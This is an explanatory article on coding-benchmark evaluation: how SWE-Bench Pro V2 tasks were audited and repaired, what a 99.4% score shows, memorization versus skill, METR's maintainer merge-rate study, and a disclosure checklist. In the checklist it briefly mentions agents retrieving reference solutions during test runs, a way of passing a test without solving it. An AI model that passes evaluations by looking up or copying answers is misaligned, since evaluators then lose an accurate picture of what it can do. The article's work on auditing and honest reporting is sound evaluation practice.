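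In the final round of audits, models flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing them, or about two hours per task. If a hidden test required something the instruction left out, the engineers added it to the instruction. They did not rewrite tests to match the instructions, and they discarded tasks whose tests were at fault.

In one task, agents had to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test required `Sample`, but agents that followed the instruction reported `Sample.app`. The repaired instruction tells the agent to remove the `.app` ending.

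A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then checked the repair by solving the task from the new instruction alone. The repair went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

This is a good check that the instruction contains enough information. It can't show that the tests accept every valid solution, because a second engineer might make the same choices as the first by chance. It also doesn't show whether the tests would reject a poor solution.

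Human review before release does not find every fault. OpenAI had three developers screen each task in SWE-bench Verified, but Epoch AI still estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. After a later audit, OpenAI put the rate at 16% or more. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, some faults become apparent only when a strong model submits sensible code and fails. Benchmarks therefore need continued maintenance, with a new version number whenever the tasks change.

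### What a score of 99.4% means

Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks in Version 2, or 99.4%. Several other models were close behind, though some of them did much worse elsewhere:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Hard split (51 tasks) | ExpertCrowd-SWE runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% | 23.4% |
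| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% | – |

The 99.4% is good evidence that Opus 5 can produce passing solutions to almost all these tasks without looking them up. It also suggests that defects in the benchmark caused many of the earlier failures. For example, before the repairs, a grading error caused 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail, and no runs failed that way afterward.

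The sealed environment prevents retrieval during the test but, as the researchers acknowledge, not memorization. The score therefore doesn't show how many tasks Opus 5 would have solved without training on the repositories, and *p0* in the inflation formula is still unknown. Even a score close to 100% could come from skill, memory or both.

It also doesn't show that Opus 5 improved by almost 20 points since the 80.3% record, because the new version has clearer instructions, different grading and fewer tasks. The researchers also used runs by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find defects, so they were more likely to notice faults that affected those two models. Any advantage is probably modest, because Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 weren't used to find defects and still outscored GPT-5.6 Sol.

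The ExpertCrowd-SWE results show that near-perfect scores don't generalize to all programming. Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% of the tasks in Version 2 but earned full credit in only 8.6% of its ExpertCrowd-SWE runs. This gap doesn't measure contamination, because Vrdoljak and colleagues deliberately selected tasks that current models found difficult, and the typical solution changes 471 lines.

The Hard split is better for comparing models than for estimating their general ability, since the researchers chose its tasks partly because models had failed them. It also has only 51 tasks, so Gemini's score of 58.8% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

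### Whether maintainers would merge the solution

Even a solution that an agent worked out by itself may not be good enough to use. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

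Reviewers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had actually merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR used this figure to adjust the models' results:

**adjusted merge rate = share of tasks with a patch that maintainers would merge / 0.68**

If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 points below automated test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug.

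METR's error estimate understates the uncertainty in the gap because it doesn't include the sampling error in the 68% acceptance rate, which comes from only 47 fixes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, but it favors them in that the maintainers ignored missing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

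Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar gap in tasks that require restructuring code. On tests alone, every model they analyzed would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. With expert criteria for maintainable code and proper cleanup, the best model in the same harness scored 38.6%.

Maintainer review doesn't detect prior exposure. Maintainers would probably favor an agent that copied the reference fix, since they originally chose that version. Evaluators need separate evidence for how the agent found its solution and for whether the solution is good.

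### A reporting checklist

Published scores often lack the details that readers need to judge them. Angulo and colleagues examined 41 model releases and evaluation papers. Only 13% reported the budget for a score (limits such as time and attempts), and none addressed all five types of exposure. These figures are approximate because the two people who classified the documents often disagreed.

Angulo and colleagues propose a standard disclosure form in which "unknown" is a valid answer. This is sensible, because a tester outside the company usually can't know what a model's training data contained. A short report could cover the following:

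- **Tasks:** the benchmark's version, the number and source of the tasks, and how many have solutions older than the model's training cutoff.
- **System:** the model, effort setting, harness, prompt and tools.
- **Budget:** the limits on time, steps and cost, the number of attempts per task, and the treatment of unfinished runs.
- **Access:** the websites, package registries and repository history available to the agent, with open and sealed scores if both exist.
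- **Grading:** the location of the final tests, any known faulty tasks, and any review of quality beyond the tests.
- **Audit:** the number of transcripts reviewed, the method, and the number of passes in which the agent retrieved a solution.
- **Memorization:** the screening method, the excluded tasks, and every model's score with and without them.
- **Uncertainty:** the margin for the choice of tasks, and direct comparisons between models on the same tasks.
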